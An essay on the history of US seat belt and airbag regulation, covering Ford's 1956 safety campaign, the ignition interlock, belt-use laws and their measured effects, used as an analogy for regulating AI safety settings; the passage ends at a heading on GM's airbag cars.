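# What Car Safety Regulation Shows About Leaving AI Safety to Consumer Choice

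## Why buyers may choose less safety than society wants

The safety of a consumer product can depend on what buyers choose to pay for, or on legal requirements that bind every maker and user. Car safety in the United States moved from the first towards the second. As Albaum (2005) recounts in *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, Ford and Chrysler announced seat belts as optional extras in 1955. In 1966 Congress told the federal government to write safety standards for new cars, and one of the first required seat belts. Long disputes over airbags, automatic braking and speed warnings followed.

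Artificial intelligence (AI) products now offer the same kind of choice. A programmer can let an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, delete files without asking, or can make it request approval first. Seat belts, speed warnings and approval requests are all safety settings, meaning safety properties that a maker fixes or a user adjusts. Experience with cars offers evidence on whether people left to themselves pick settings that are good for everyone, and whether a legal requirement, or mandate, does better.

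### Seat belts as an argument about AI

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars for advice on governing AI, just after vetoing an AI safety bill. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses seat belts to dispute the idea that safety comes at the expense of innovation. It argues that belts do not interfere with a car's purpose, and that belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones or make cars unaffordable. The report also acknowledges three limits to the comparison. Wearing a belt greatly reduces the wearer's own risk, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. Governments can regulate cars on their own roads more easily than software that crosses borders, and AI changes many times faster than cars did.

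Their argument supports the view that a safety requirement can be inexpensive, but it does not explain why one was needed. On a less flattering reading of the same history, carmakers skimped on safety because their customers wanted them to. Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety, and Chevrolet still outsold it. If this reading is right, competition gave customers what they wanted, as it usually does, and the dispute is about whether they chose well.

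People in AI disagree along similar lines. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025), Amodei, president of the AI developer Anthropic, told WIRED that customers want reliable products and that "No one says, 'We want a less safe product'". She compares her company's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's crash-test studies. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that cutting corners is often profitable. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants.

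These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's point holds best for harm that customers suffer themselves and can foresee. Other people breathed the extra exhaust from Volkswagen's cars, and its customers had no way to measure it.

### Where private choice falls short

Car exhaust causes external harm, which is harm to people other than the buyer or user. Someone who buys better brakes protects pedestrians and other drivers as well as herself, but she pays the full price and gets only part of the benefit. The same reasoning supports laws against speeding and drunk driving. It is a much weaker explanation for seat belt laws, because most of a belt's benefit goes to the wearer, although other people pay part of an unbelted driver's hospital bill through insurance premiums and taxes.

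Makers face a similar problem when they share safety advances. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel observes that a firm that publishes a new safety technique pays to invent it, while its rivals copy it. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, and Arbel credits Volvo's later reputation for safety to that decision, but a company cannot count on such a return. Arbel wants governments to reward AI safety with tax credits, purchasing preferences and prizes.

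A buyer may also be unable to tell how safe a product is. The Senate committee that reported on the 1966 bill wrote, in a passage Albaum reproduces, that the individual buyer "is incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars". A buyer can learn how the seats feel on a test drive, but not what the steering column does in a collision. Most owners never have a serious crash, so they do not find out afterwards either. This also weakens the maker's incentive to add protection, because a company has trouble charging for protection that nobody can see. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, examined poor information and harm to others as the two possible sources of market failure in car safety, meaning reasons why an unregulated market might produce a worse result than it could.

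Psychologists have identified another problem that better information may not fix. Few people worry about the risk of a single car trip, but that risk adds up over a lifetime. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), estimated that about one in every 3.5 million person-trips by car ended in a fatal accident. For an average American making about 800 car trips a year, the chance over fifty years was about 1 in 100 for a fatal accident and about 1 in 3 for at least one disabling injury.

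The three psychologists had already seen people neglect rare disasters in a farm management game. Players could pay $500 to insure against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980, and 73 percent did. For the same premium, they could insure against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500 and, with it, the farm. The average loss was the same, but only 33 percent bought this policy.

In a follow-up on seat belts, Slovic and colleagues gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip odds or the lifetime odds. In the lifetime group, 39 percent expected to wear belts more often, while only 10 percent of the single-trip group expected any change. Support for mandatory protection was 78 percent in the lifetime group and 54 percent in the single-trip group. These results are suggestive at most, because each set of figures came with a statement telling readers what to conclude, and nobody checked whether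 participants later wore seat belts.

Safety features can also be a nuisance to use. A driver buys a seat belt once but has to fasten it tens of thousands of times. Nearly every trip ends safely, so drivers usually see no benefit from buckling up and save themselves the effort when they don't. The decision can vary by trip. The Association for Psychological Science suggests in *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* that passengers skip the belt in taxis partly from lack of habit and partly because a short city ride does not feel risky.

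William Haddon, a public health physician, became the first head of the federal road safety agency in 1966. He and his colleague James Goddard distinguished active protection, such as a seat belt, which works only if the user does something each time, from passive protection, such as an airbag, which works without the user's help. They argued that public health agencies had consistently done much better with measures that did not need the public's continued cooperation. A town that treats its water, for example, does not have to persuade every household to boil it. Haddon and Goddard concluded that passive measures should come first and should be introduced without waiting for public demand.

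### Putting a price on a small risk

None of this shows how much safety is enough. To compare a safety device's benefit with its price, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $13 million. The figure does not measure what a particular person's life is worth, or what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

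The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value that the department's analysts use, currently $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. Economists infer such values mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and the extra money buyers pay for safer cars, and their results vary widely. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) cites one survey with a range of $2.0 million to $3.3 million and another with a range of $5.0 million to $11.7 million, in 2010 dollars.

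In a hypothetical example, a device lowers the owner's risk of death by 2 in 100,000 over the life of the car and lowers the total risk to strangers by the same amount. At $13 million per statistical life, each reduction is worth $260. The owner knows this, has average preferences and gives no weight to strangers' safety.

| | Device costs $300 | Device costs $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the owner | $260 | $260 |
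| Benefit to strangers | $260 | $260 |
| Owner's net result from buying | −$40 | −$340 |
| Society's net result | +$220 | −$80 |

At $300 the owner declines, which is sensible from his own point of view, but society forgoes a gain of $220 that a mandate would capture. At $600 he declines again, and this is also the right choice for society, because a mandate would spend $600 to obtain $520 worth of safety. Across a million cars the device prevents 40 deaths, so each death prevented costs $7.5 million at the lower price and $15 million at the higher one. If each death prevented is valued at the department's current $14.2 million, each benefit rises to $284. The owner would still lose by buying the device at either price, and society would still gain from a mandate at $300 and lose from one at $600.

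So external harm justifies a mandate here only when the device costs between $260 and $520. Below $260, an informed owner would buy it without a mandate, but one who misjudges the risk may not. If the device cost $200 and the owner believed it half as effective as it is, he would value it at $130 and not buy it, even though its benefit to him alone is worth $260.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether people who don't wear seat belts are weighing the risk sensibly. At the 1970s risk of one fatal accident in 3.5 million trips and today's value of $13 million per statistical life, a belt that halved the risk would be worth nearly $2 a trip. A driver who doesn't wear one either would pay more than that to avoid a few seconds of effort and some discomfort, or is ignoring the risk.

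### The case for leaving safety to buyers

The owner in the example has average preferences, but real buyers differ a great deal. Rohlfs and colleagues measured this variation using used-car prices. In the 1990s a given model would have no airbags one year and airbags the next, so the price difference between neighbouring model years indicates what buyers would pay for airbags. When few cars had them, the keenest buyers set that price. As supply grew, the price fell enough to attract less interested buyers, which allowed the economists to estimate the whole range of preferences. For driver's airbags, they estimated that the buyer at the 75th percentile valued a statistical life at $7.8 million to $18.5 million, the median buyer at $6.6 million to $13.0 million, and the buyer at the 25th percentile at minus $9.6 million to plus $2.9 million.

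A negative value means that someone would pay to have the airbag removed. The economists attribute negative values to distrust of the technology. That distrust is a belief about the device rather than a taste for danger, so part of the spread in values reflects an information gap. The distrust had some basis, since newspapers reported in 1996 and 1997 that airbags put young children and short drivers at risk. A uniform rule also doesn't account for differences in how people use the product. Someone who drives a tenth as far as the average owner pays the full price for roughly a tenth of the protection, perhaps $26 worth in the example.

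Buyers can also learn the value of safety features. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered airbags because customers would pay for them, and would pay more as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Their findings suggest that much of the market would have adopted airbags without a rule. The effect of a mandate is the adoption it adds beyond that level. That level is hard to estimate for airbags because, from model year 1990, federal law already required every new car to have either a driver's airbag or automatic belts.

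Mandates have drawbacks beyond the price of the equipment. A rule that specifies a device can discourage better designs, since a maker gains nothing from one until the regulator rewrites the rule. Regulators also may not know which device is best. When Arnould and Grabowski compared ways of meeting a planned requirement for passive protection, automatic belts had high benefits relative to their cost, while the results for airbags were mixed. Officials who favoured the wrong device could have wasted much of the gain. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote that nobody, including the federal agency in charge, knew whether the benefits of car recalls justified their costs, and that the extra drives to the dealer carry their own crash risk. The economist Clifford Winston (2006), in *Government Failure*, reviewed the evidence on American economic policy more generally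 and concluded that governments often step in where no significant market failure exists, and that they could have corrected many of the real ones for much less.

The shortage of knowledge may be worse for AI. Arbel, who wants more safety, thinks the field does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a device that plainly works and that a law could require. This is one of his reasons for starting with rewards.

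### Remedies, from ratings to laws on use

Congress tried to limit the danger of frozen designs by requiring performance standards in the 1966 Act. A performance standard states the result a product must achieve in a defined test and leaves the design to the maker. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation agency that now administers the Act, sets federal vehicle safety standards and orders recalls. It might cap the force on a dummy's chest when a car hits a barrier at a set speed, and a carmaker could comply with belts, airbags or something new. According to Albaum, carmakers and their critics agreed on this principle fairly easily. Performance standards depend on a test that predicts real harm, and engineers can build one more readily for a crash than for many properties of an AI model.

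A standard of this kind is one of the stronger remedies. The weakest is a rating, such as the crash-test scores from NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded group that also supported Albaum's history. Ratings narrow the information gap but don't address harm to people other than the buyer. The owner in the example is already fully informed and still refuses the $300 device.

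If a court would make the buyer pay $13 million for each stranger his car kills, the device saves him $260 in expected damages on top of the $260 benefit to himself, so he buys it. Liability works only to the extent that victims can prove who harmed them and the person responsible can pay. A subsidy can also lead him to buy the device, and here a $50 rebate would be enough. Arbel similarly proposes a tax credit for customers who subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate.

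A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. A protective default suits cases where people would otherwise go without protection because of inconvenience or inattention, and those with good reasons to switch it off can do so easily. It protects strangers less, because the person who switches it off does not bear the harm.

In a voluntary commitment, companies publicly promise to meet a safety target but face no legal penalty if they fail. A joint promise can help when each company fears that cheaper rivals will undercut it, but any company that breaks the promise saves the cost of keeping it. In 1966, carmakers proposed writing their own standards under an exemption from antitrust law. The Senate committee was unconvinced and wrote that voluntary standards had largely failed to promote safety.

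Fitting mandates, which require a product to have a safety property, bind every maker, so none has to worry about rivals. But every buyer pays for the device, including those for whom it isn't worth the price. A fitting mandate can be enough for passive protection. Active protection also depends on the user, so a government that wants to be sure of it has to add a use mandate, a law requiring people to buckle the belt or leave the setting on. Use mandates need enforcement and, unlike rules for factories, intrude on daily conduct. Congress separated the two in 1966, giving the federal agency direct power over what manufacturers put into new cars and leaving drivers' conduct to the states, which stood to lose a tenth of their federal highway aid if they did not run an approved safety programme.

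## Seat belts: from optional extra to legal duty

American car buyers could order factory seat belts fifteen years before belts became standard, and another twenty years passed before any state required adults to wear them. Nash, one of the smaller carmakers, made the first attempt to sell them, installing belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. Ronan (1979) recounts in *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, that the company checked a year later and found that people had used only 1,000 of them. George Romney, whose company had absorbed Nash, later told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out.

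### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Ford made a more serious attempt with its 1956 models. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division and later became Secretary of Defense, had read Cornell University's research on crash injuries and wanted to sell cars on safety. Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a deeply recessed hub, and a mirror designed to shed less broken glass. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost extra. Few customers knew how to value seat belts. Each belt cost Ford about $5, and Ronan estimates that putting five in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost more than $37 million.

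Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. In live television tests, a crane hooked into a seat belt and lifted the car off the ground.

General Motors (GM), which sold about half the country's cars, opposed belts. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that concluded in a report that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and might cause injuries. The committee relied partly on an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the committee never published them. By late 1955 GM was offering belts as an option too.

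Chevrolet, GM's biggest brand, advertised horsepower and racing wins, and that winter it pulled ahead of Ford. In January 1956 Ford's management told its publicists to play down safety, and by late summer its advertisements no longer mentioned it. Henry Ford II complained to a reporter that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars," according to *The Outsider*, a profile of McNamara in Invention & Technology. People in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, and they repeated this for decades.

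### Did safety fail to sell?

The slogan combines two claims, that the campaign reduced Ford's car sales and that buyers did not want safety equipment. Sales figures give the first claim little support. Factory sales fell 26.6 percent across the industry in 1956, and Ford's fell slightly less, by 25.5 percent. According to Ronan, the Ford company's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent.

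Sources disagree about how Ford's sales compared with Chevrolet's alone. Invention & Technology says Chevrolet's lead over Ford grew from 67,000 cars in 1955 to 190,000 in 1956. *Sales Ad Saturday*, a post on an enthusiasts' website, puts the 1955 lead at about 250,000 and says Ford closed much of the gap the next year. The post also warns that sales records from the period are sketchy and that some people count by model year and others by calendar year, which may explain the conflict.

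Even a widening gap would not prove the campaign did harm. Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford expected a poor year anyway. Some people in the Ford Division believed the safety theme had helped sell about 200,000 more cars than the company had expected, and Albaum reports that some executives thought sales would have been lower without it. But these people had a stake in the campaign, and nobody could compare buyers who had seen the advertisements with similar buyers who had not. The surveys are also inconclusive. At the Chicago car show, 31 percent of people who said they would like a Ford gave safety as their major reason, but only 14 percent of people who went on to buy one called it their most important motive.

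Demand for belts is easier to measure, because customers had to pay for them separately. Ford's own figures are far higher than the one in a popular retelling, in which only 2 percent of its buyers took a $27 seat belt option. A few months into the model year, the company reported that 20 percent of buyers were ordering belts from the factory and another 10 percent were having dealers install them. Its November 1956 press release put the total for the first year at one buyer in seven, and Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2 percent. McNamara testified that buckle makers who had been supplying about 50 a month could not keep up when Ford wanted 1,000 a day.

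Ford's prices may explain the 2 percent figure. Chuck Gardiner's *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, an enthusiast's collection of sales literature, lists Safety Package B, which combined padding with two front belts, at $27. Padding alone cost $18 and a single belt $5. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, a museum record of the original brochure, describes belts as a $9 option, so customers could buy belts without the package. If the 2 percent comes from a real count, it is probably the share of buyers who chose the package, while other customers bought belts separately. This is an inference from the price list, since no sales record ties the number to the package. The figure deserves little weight beside Ford's as a measure of demand for belts.

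Most Ford buyers still went without seat belts. One in seven chose them, which was a good start for a new option (power steering had reached 4 percent in its first year). Ronan estimates that across the industry, only 5 to 7 percent of people who bought 1956 models also bought belts.

Padding sold much better than seat belts. Customers ordered it on 45 percent of 1956 Fords, even though it cost twice as much as a pair of belts. Some buyers may have liked how it looked, but padding is also passive protection, which works without being fastened. The standard equipment protected everyone who drove a 1956 Ford, including people who had chosen the car for its engine. Researchers at Cornell later found that the new latches had cut door openings in crashes by up to 60 percent and that the steering wheel had halved chest injuries.

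People who declined seat belts often had poor information. Many thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, or feared that a belt would trap them in a fire or under water. In Cornell's data, 0.2 percent of crashes that caused injuries involved fire, and 0.3 percent involved submersion.

Others had reason for caution, because no buyer could tell a strong belt from a weak one in a shop. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands of belt in 1956, and two-thirds failed, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. By the early 1960s the number of belt makers had grown about tenfold, and Time's *Autos the Belts Have Fastened* described a belt that snapped in a 15-mile-an-hour collision although its maker claimed it could withstand 6,000 pounds.

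### Doctors, Nader and the 1966 Act

By then doctors had been pressing for belts for a decade. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wondered why, ran the crash-injury research at Cornell. He compared motorists to fragile valuables shipped loose in a box. His project had police officers and doctors fill in forms on every wreck in selected areas. The first results, in 1954, showed that people thrown from their cars had more than double the risk of significant injury.

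In 1955, Ford ran its own comparison of 81 cars with belts and 81 without, matched by make, weight, age, seating position and type of crash. It found about 60 percent less injury with belts. The small sample made the estimate rough, but the aviation research also suggested that belts reduce injury.

In February 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked carmakers to provide adequate seat belts. By the end of the year the American Medical Association had given up on persuasion and wanted a national body to regulate car design. The Autopian's *Some People Hated Seatbelts in the 1950s* quotes the neurologist Hunter Shelden, who wrote that year that belts would prevent many injuries and deaths "if only the public will fasten them".

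State governments acted before Congress did. After New York passed a law in 1961, the big carmakers put anchor points for lap belts in all their 1962 models, and they made front lap belts standard from January 1964. That was four years before a federal standard took effect, but states were already passing laws and threatening more, which complicates any estimate of the share of cars that would have had belts if no rule had required them.

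Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who was helping a Senate subcommittee prepare hearings on traffic safety, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in late 1965. He attacked the design of GM's Corvair and argued that engineers could fix cars more easily than anyone could fix drivers. GM hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in lawsuits over the Corvair. They also looked into his personal life, his politics and his attitude towards Jews. When the story came out, GM's president apologised to Nader in front of the subcommittee.

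In Albaum's account, the scandal weakened the industry's resistance while Congress was deciding what to do. The carmakers' association dropped its opposition in April 1966, both houses passed the safety bill unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September. The public already supported requiring belts. In a Gallup poll in April 1965, 55 percent said the law should require them in new cars and only 15 percent said it should not.

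### Belts in every car, on few people

The federal standard of 1968 required lap belts at every seat and shoulder belts for the driver and the front passenger by the door. Front lap belts were already standard equipment, so the rule mainly added shoulder belts and rear lap belts.

Carmakers fought a rule requiring shoulder belts. In August 1967 GM showed federal officials films of crash tests in which unbelted passengers flew forward from the back seat and hit the heads of people in front who were held in place by shoulder belts. The major American companies then announced that they would leave shoulder belts out of their early 1968 models, which they were building before the rule took effect. GM used the films to argue against the belts, but they also showed that a person who does not buckle up can injure someone who does.

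Volvo, which had been fitting shoulder belts since 1959, answered with a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. Nobody wearing Volvo's belts had died in a crash below 60 miles an hour, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12. But only about 25 percent of the Swedish drivers had been wearing their belts, and only 16 percent of the 20-year-olds had.

Americans wore their seat belts even less. Researchers in the late 1960s estimated lap belt use at 15 to 20 percent. About a third of motorists told NHTSA that they wore a belt when they had one, but observers who looked into cars saw only a fifth doing so. Ten years later almost every car on the road had belts, but use was no higher. AAA Northeast's *Seat Belt History Timeline* puts it at 11 to 14 percent in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A similar share of Ford buyers had paid for belts in 1956, although that figure measures purchases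 rather than use.

The requirement to fit seat belts had removed most of the obstacles that kept buyers away in the 1950s. Buyers no longer had to choose a brand, trust a label or pay a mechanic to drill through the floor. The remaining obstacle was the nuisance of fastening the belt on every trip. Haddon, the federal agency's first head, would have preferred passive protection from the start, but he told senators in 1967 that restraint technology was not yet ready. His agency later turned to airbags to provide that protection.

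The fitting rule did eventually help by making it practical to require belt use. A state cannot sensibly fine people for not wearing belts that their cars lack, but by the 1980s enough old cars had been scrapped that nearly everyone had a belt to wear.

### The car that would not start

Before any state passed a law requiring seat belt use, NHTSA tried to enforce it through the design of the car. The agency planned to require passive protection in all new cars from August 1975. For the two years before then, it let carmakers fit an ignition interlock instead, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Ford had promoted the interlock as an alternative to airbags, and most carmakers chose it for their 1974 models.

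The device relied on sensors in the front seats, so a dog or a bag of groceries could trigger it just as an unbelted passenger would. A faulty sensor could also strand a driver who had buckled up. Owners disconnected the device or fastened the belt once and sat on it.

Even so, the interlock raised belt use more than anything before it. Leon Robertson, a researcher at IIHS, observed drivers on the road and found that nearly 60 percent of those in interlock cars wore belts, compared with fewer than 30 percent in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. Some of that gain might have faded as more owners learned to get around the interlock.

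Angry owners complained to their representatives, and in October 1974, little more than a year after the first interlock cars went on sale, Congress forbade NHTSA to require an interlock or accept one as a way of meeting its standard. It also barred the agency from requiring a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. In 2012 Congress lifted the limit on buzzers and let carmakers use interlocks if they wished, but NHTSA still may not require them.

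### Laws that made people buckle up

Compulsion returned ten years later, this time as laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The Australian state of Victoria had had such a law since 1970, and New York's, the first in the United States, took effect on December 1, 1984. In a poll that year, 65 percent of Americans opposed such laws. Some drivers challenged them in court, and others cut the belts out of their cars.

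States passed belt-use laws partly because of the dispute over airbags. In July 1984 the federal government ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws. This gave carmakers that did not want to install airbags a strong reason to lobby for such laws. Albaum notes that opponents of mandatory airbags regularly proposed mandatory belt use instead. By 1987, 29 states had passed laws, and by the end of 1995 every state except New Hampshire required adults to wear belts.

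Seat belt use began to rise with those laws. The figures below come from different kinds of survey, and the 1987 figure covers only a group of cities, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Period | Legal position | People wearing belts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Belts standard, no use laws | 15–20% |
| Late 1970s to early 1980s | Belts standard, no use laws | 11–14% |
| 1987 | Use laws in 29 states | 42% |
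| 1994 | Use laws in nearly every state | 58% |
| 2000 | Use laws in every state but New Hampshire | 71% |
| 2017 | Use laws in every state but New Hampshire | 89.7% |
| 2024 | Use laws in every state but New Hampshire | 91.2% |

The public disliked seat belt use laws in advance about as much as it came to dislike the interlock, but the laws survived, partly because they demanded less. An interlock checked every driver at every start, even one who was only moving a car up the driveway. A use law affected unbelted drivers only if a police officer noticed, and most states at first allowed only secondary enforcement, meaning that police could ticket a driver for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for something else, such as speeding. Fines were also small, with many states setting the base amount at $25 or less. People who hated the law could ignore it at little risk, while everyone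 else got used to buckling up.

States then tightened the rules. In 1993 California switched to primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver solely for a seat belt violation, and most states have since done the same. The interlock, by contrast, took full effect in almost every new car in a single model year, so people had no time to adjust.

The interlock was also politically easier to remove than the use laws. Congress could end it nationwide with one vote, and it had few committed defenders, since carmakers had accepted it mainly to avoid airbags and many safety advocates wanted airbags instead. Opponents of use laws had to win state by state. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their laws in 1986, but both states passed new ones in the 1990s. In the other states, the carmakers' lobbying money supported the mandate.

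### How much the laws changed

The table cannot show how much of the increase came from the laws, because other things changed too. Belts became more comfortable, governments ran publicity campaigns, and attitudes to risk may have shifted. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav addressed this problem using yearly figures on belt use and road deaths for all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States passed their laws in different years, so Cohen and Einav could compare the change in a state that had just adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as better roads, and of national trends that affect every state alike.

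Seat belt laws are estimated to have raised belt use by about 11 percentage points under secondary enforcement and about 22 under primary enforcement. Letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt therefore roughly doubled the effect, even though the duty to wear one was the same.

A simple comparison of belt use and deaths could make belts look less useful than they are, because people may buckle up more where driving is more dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the part of the increase in belt use that the laws had produced. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in use, for example from 50 to 55 percent of people, reduced deaths among car occupants by roughly 1.3 percent.

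That is a real gain, but smaller than expected from simple arithmetic. If belts halve the risk of death and everyone faces the same risk, moving from 50 to 55 percent use should cut deaths by about 3.3 percent. NHTSA's estimates of the benefit were also well above what Cohen and Einav found. The actual gain may be smaller because the drivers most prone to serious crashes are the last to obey a belt law, so the people it persuades are safer than average to begin with. A less likely explanation is that belted drivers take more risks, since Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

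More recent figures fit the finding on enforcement. In 2017, belt use averaged about 91 percent in states with primary enforcement and about 83 percent in states with secondary enforcement. This is weaker evidence, since states that choose strict laws may differ in other ways.

New Hampshire, which still has no belt law for adults, had the lowest rate of any state that year, at 67.6 percent, but this was still about five times the national rate before New York's law. Habits learned in neighbouring states probably helped, as did New Hampshire's own law for children and teenagers, so its rate does not show what would have happened if no state had ever passed a law. It does mean that today's laws do not account for the whole rise from 14 percent to 91 percent. A law requiring adults in New Hampshire to wear belts would mainly affect the third who don't already.

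## Airbags: resistance, delay and a change in demand

In 1968 about four in five American motorists left their seat belts unfastened, and William Haddon thought airbags could protect them anyway. An airbag is a fabric cushion packed into the steering wheel or dashboard. When a sensor detects a crash, gas fills the cushion within a few hundredths of a second, and it catches the person's head and chest before they hit the inside of the car. Eaton, Yale & Towne, a parts supplier, was developing one with Ford. That July, Haddon told engineers from Eaton and the four main American carmakers that, after some improvements to the car body, airbags should be the highest priority for everyone concerned with road safety. He also warned them against forcing airbags on the public before fully evaluating them. Federal law did not require airbags in every new car until thirty years later.

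Albaum's account of the dispute closely documents dates, memos and sales figures, but he admits that it has no "pretensions to neutrality or objectivity". He sat for eighteen years on the board of IIHS, which campaigned for airbags, and was an officer of an insurance company that did the same. Several economists who studied airbags reached less favourable conclusions about them or about the need for a rule.

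### What the rule demanded

The 1966 Act called for performance standards, so NHTSA's rule required "passive restraints" without naming airbags. In the main test, a car carrying unbelted dummies hit a solid barrier at 30 miles an hour, and the forces on the dummies had to stay below set limits. Early versions of the rule also covered rear seats, side impacts and rollovers, although carmakers had no established way to meet the side-impact test.

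Officials wrote the rule with airbags in mind, but other devices could satisfy it. Inventors proposed a falling net and a blanket that deployed by itself. The only serious alternative to the airbag was the automatic belt, which wraps itself around the occupant. Volkswagen sold one that crossed the chest, with a padded panel to hold the knees. Automatic belts cost less than airbags and suited small cars, where a bag has less time to inflate.

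In 1974 NHTSA required automatic belts to have a push-button release, so that people could get out after a crash. The release also let owners unhook the belt once and leave it hanging, which made its protection a default they could opt out of.

The compliance date kept moving. The table gives the main decisions on front seats.

| Decision | What the government did | When passive protection would start |
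|---|---|---|
| June 1969 | Announced a possible rule | By January 1972 |
| May 1970 | Proposed a rule | January 1973 |
| November 1970 | Issued the rule | July 1973 |
| March 1971 | Revised it | August 1973 |
| October 1971 | Proposed a delay, after White House pressure | August 1975 |
| December 1976 | Chose a voluntary trial instead | No date |
| June 1977 | Issued a new rule | September 1981 for large cars, September 1983 for all |
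| October 1981 | Withdrew the rule | No date |
| July 1984 | Issued another rule | September 1986 for some cars, September 1989 for all |
| December 1991 | Required airbags by name | 1998 model year for cars, 1999 for light trucks |

### The industry's objections

General Motors supported airbags at first. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts, and in 1970 the company offered to make airbags standard on all its cars by the autumn of 1974. Ford turned against airbags in 1970, and by 1975 the whole industry opposed a passive restraint rule.

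One objection was that the crash test did not give repeatable results. Chrysler, Ford and American Motors took this complaint to a federal appeals court. In December 1972 the court upheld NHTSA's power to demand technology that did not yet exist, but two of the three judges agreed that the agency had described its dummy too loosely. For instance, the neck was not flexible enough, and the agency had not specified how to build the head. NHTSA had to adopt a better dummy, which GM had helped to develop.

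Carmakers also doubted that airbags would be reliable. In 1969 Ford's chief body engineer pushed a button to set one off outside a public meeting, and nothing happened. The industry worried more that a bag would go off by accident and make a driver lose control, a fear that proved largely unfounded. GM tested this by setting off bags without warning while people were driving, and none of them lost control. By April 1976 NHTSA knew of six accidental inflations, three of them in service garages.

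Airbags cost more than the government had predicted but less than carmakers had. In 1977 the Department of Transportation estimated that front airbags would add $112 to the price of a car, while GM said $193 and Ford $235. Twenty years later the risk analyst John Graham and his colleagues put the cost of a pair at $410. In late-1990s money, the government's estimate comes to about $300 and the carmakers' to about $510 and $620.

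The carmakers' favourite argument was that the government should require people to wear belts, because belts worked better than airbags when worn. Four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of the victims, while lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that supported airbags, objected that the sample contained too many severe crashes, but later research confirmed that belts protect people better. NHTSA itself came to believe that getting 70 percent of people to wear belts would be about as beneficial as putting airbags in every car.

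Douglas Toms, who ran the agency from 1970 to 1973, replied that he doubted any state legislature would pass a belt-use law. His prediction was fair for the 1970s, when bills failed in state after state, but wrong for the 1980s.

The most serious objection was that an airbag could injure the person it was supposed to protect. In August 1969 GM described a test in which a bag struck a dummy of a six-year-old leaning on the dashboard and threw it back with lethal force. Ford found a similar danger to a standing child. By 1972 GM's engineers had reported good results with a bag that inflated more gently, and federal officials began to treat the problem as solved. When the department issued its 1977 rule, it predicted that any injuries from airbags would be minor to moderate.

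Ford also advertised against airbags and appealed directly to President Richard Nixon. On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, met Nixon in the Oval Office, where a hidden recorder was running. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's assistant John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to order John Volpe, the transportation secretary, to stop the airbag regulations. Volpe protested in writing, but Nixon refused to change his mind.

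That autumn the department proposed a two-year delay and allowed the ignition interlock in the meantime. According to a White House memo, carmakers found the new rule "entirely acceptable" but would say publicly that they wanted a later date. There is no direct evidence that the idea for the interlock came from the White House.

### General Motors sells 10,000 airbag cars

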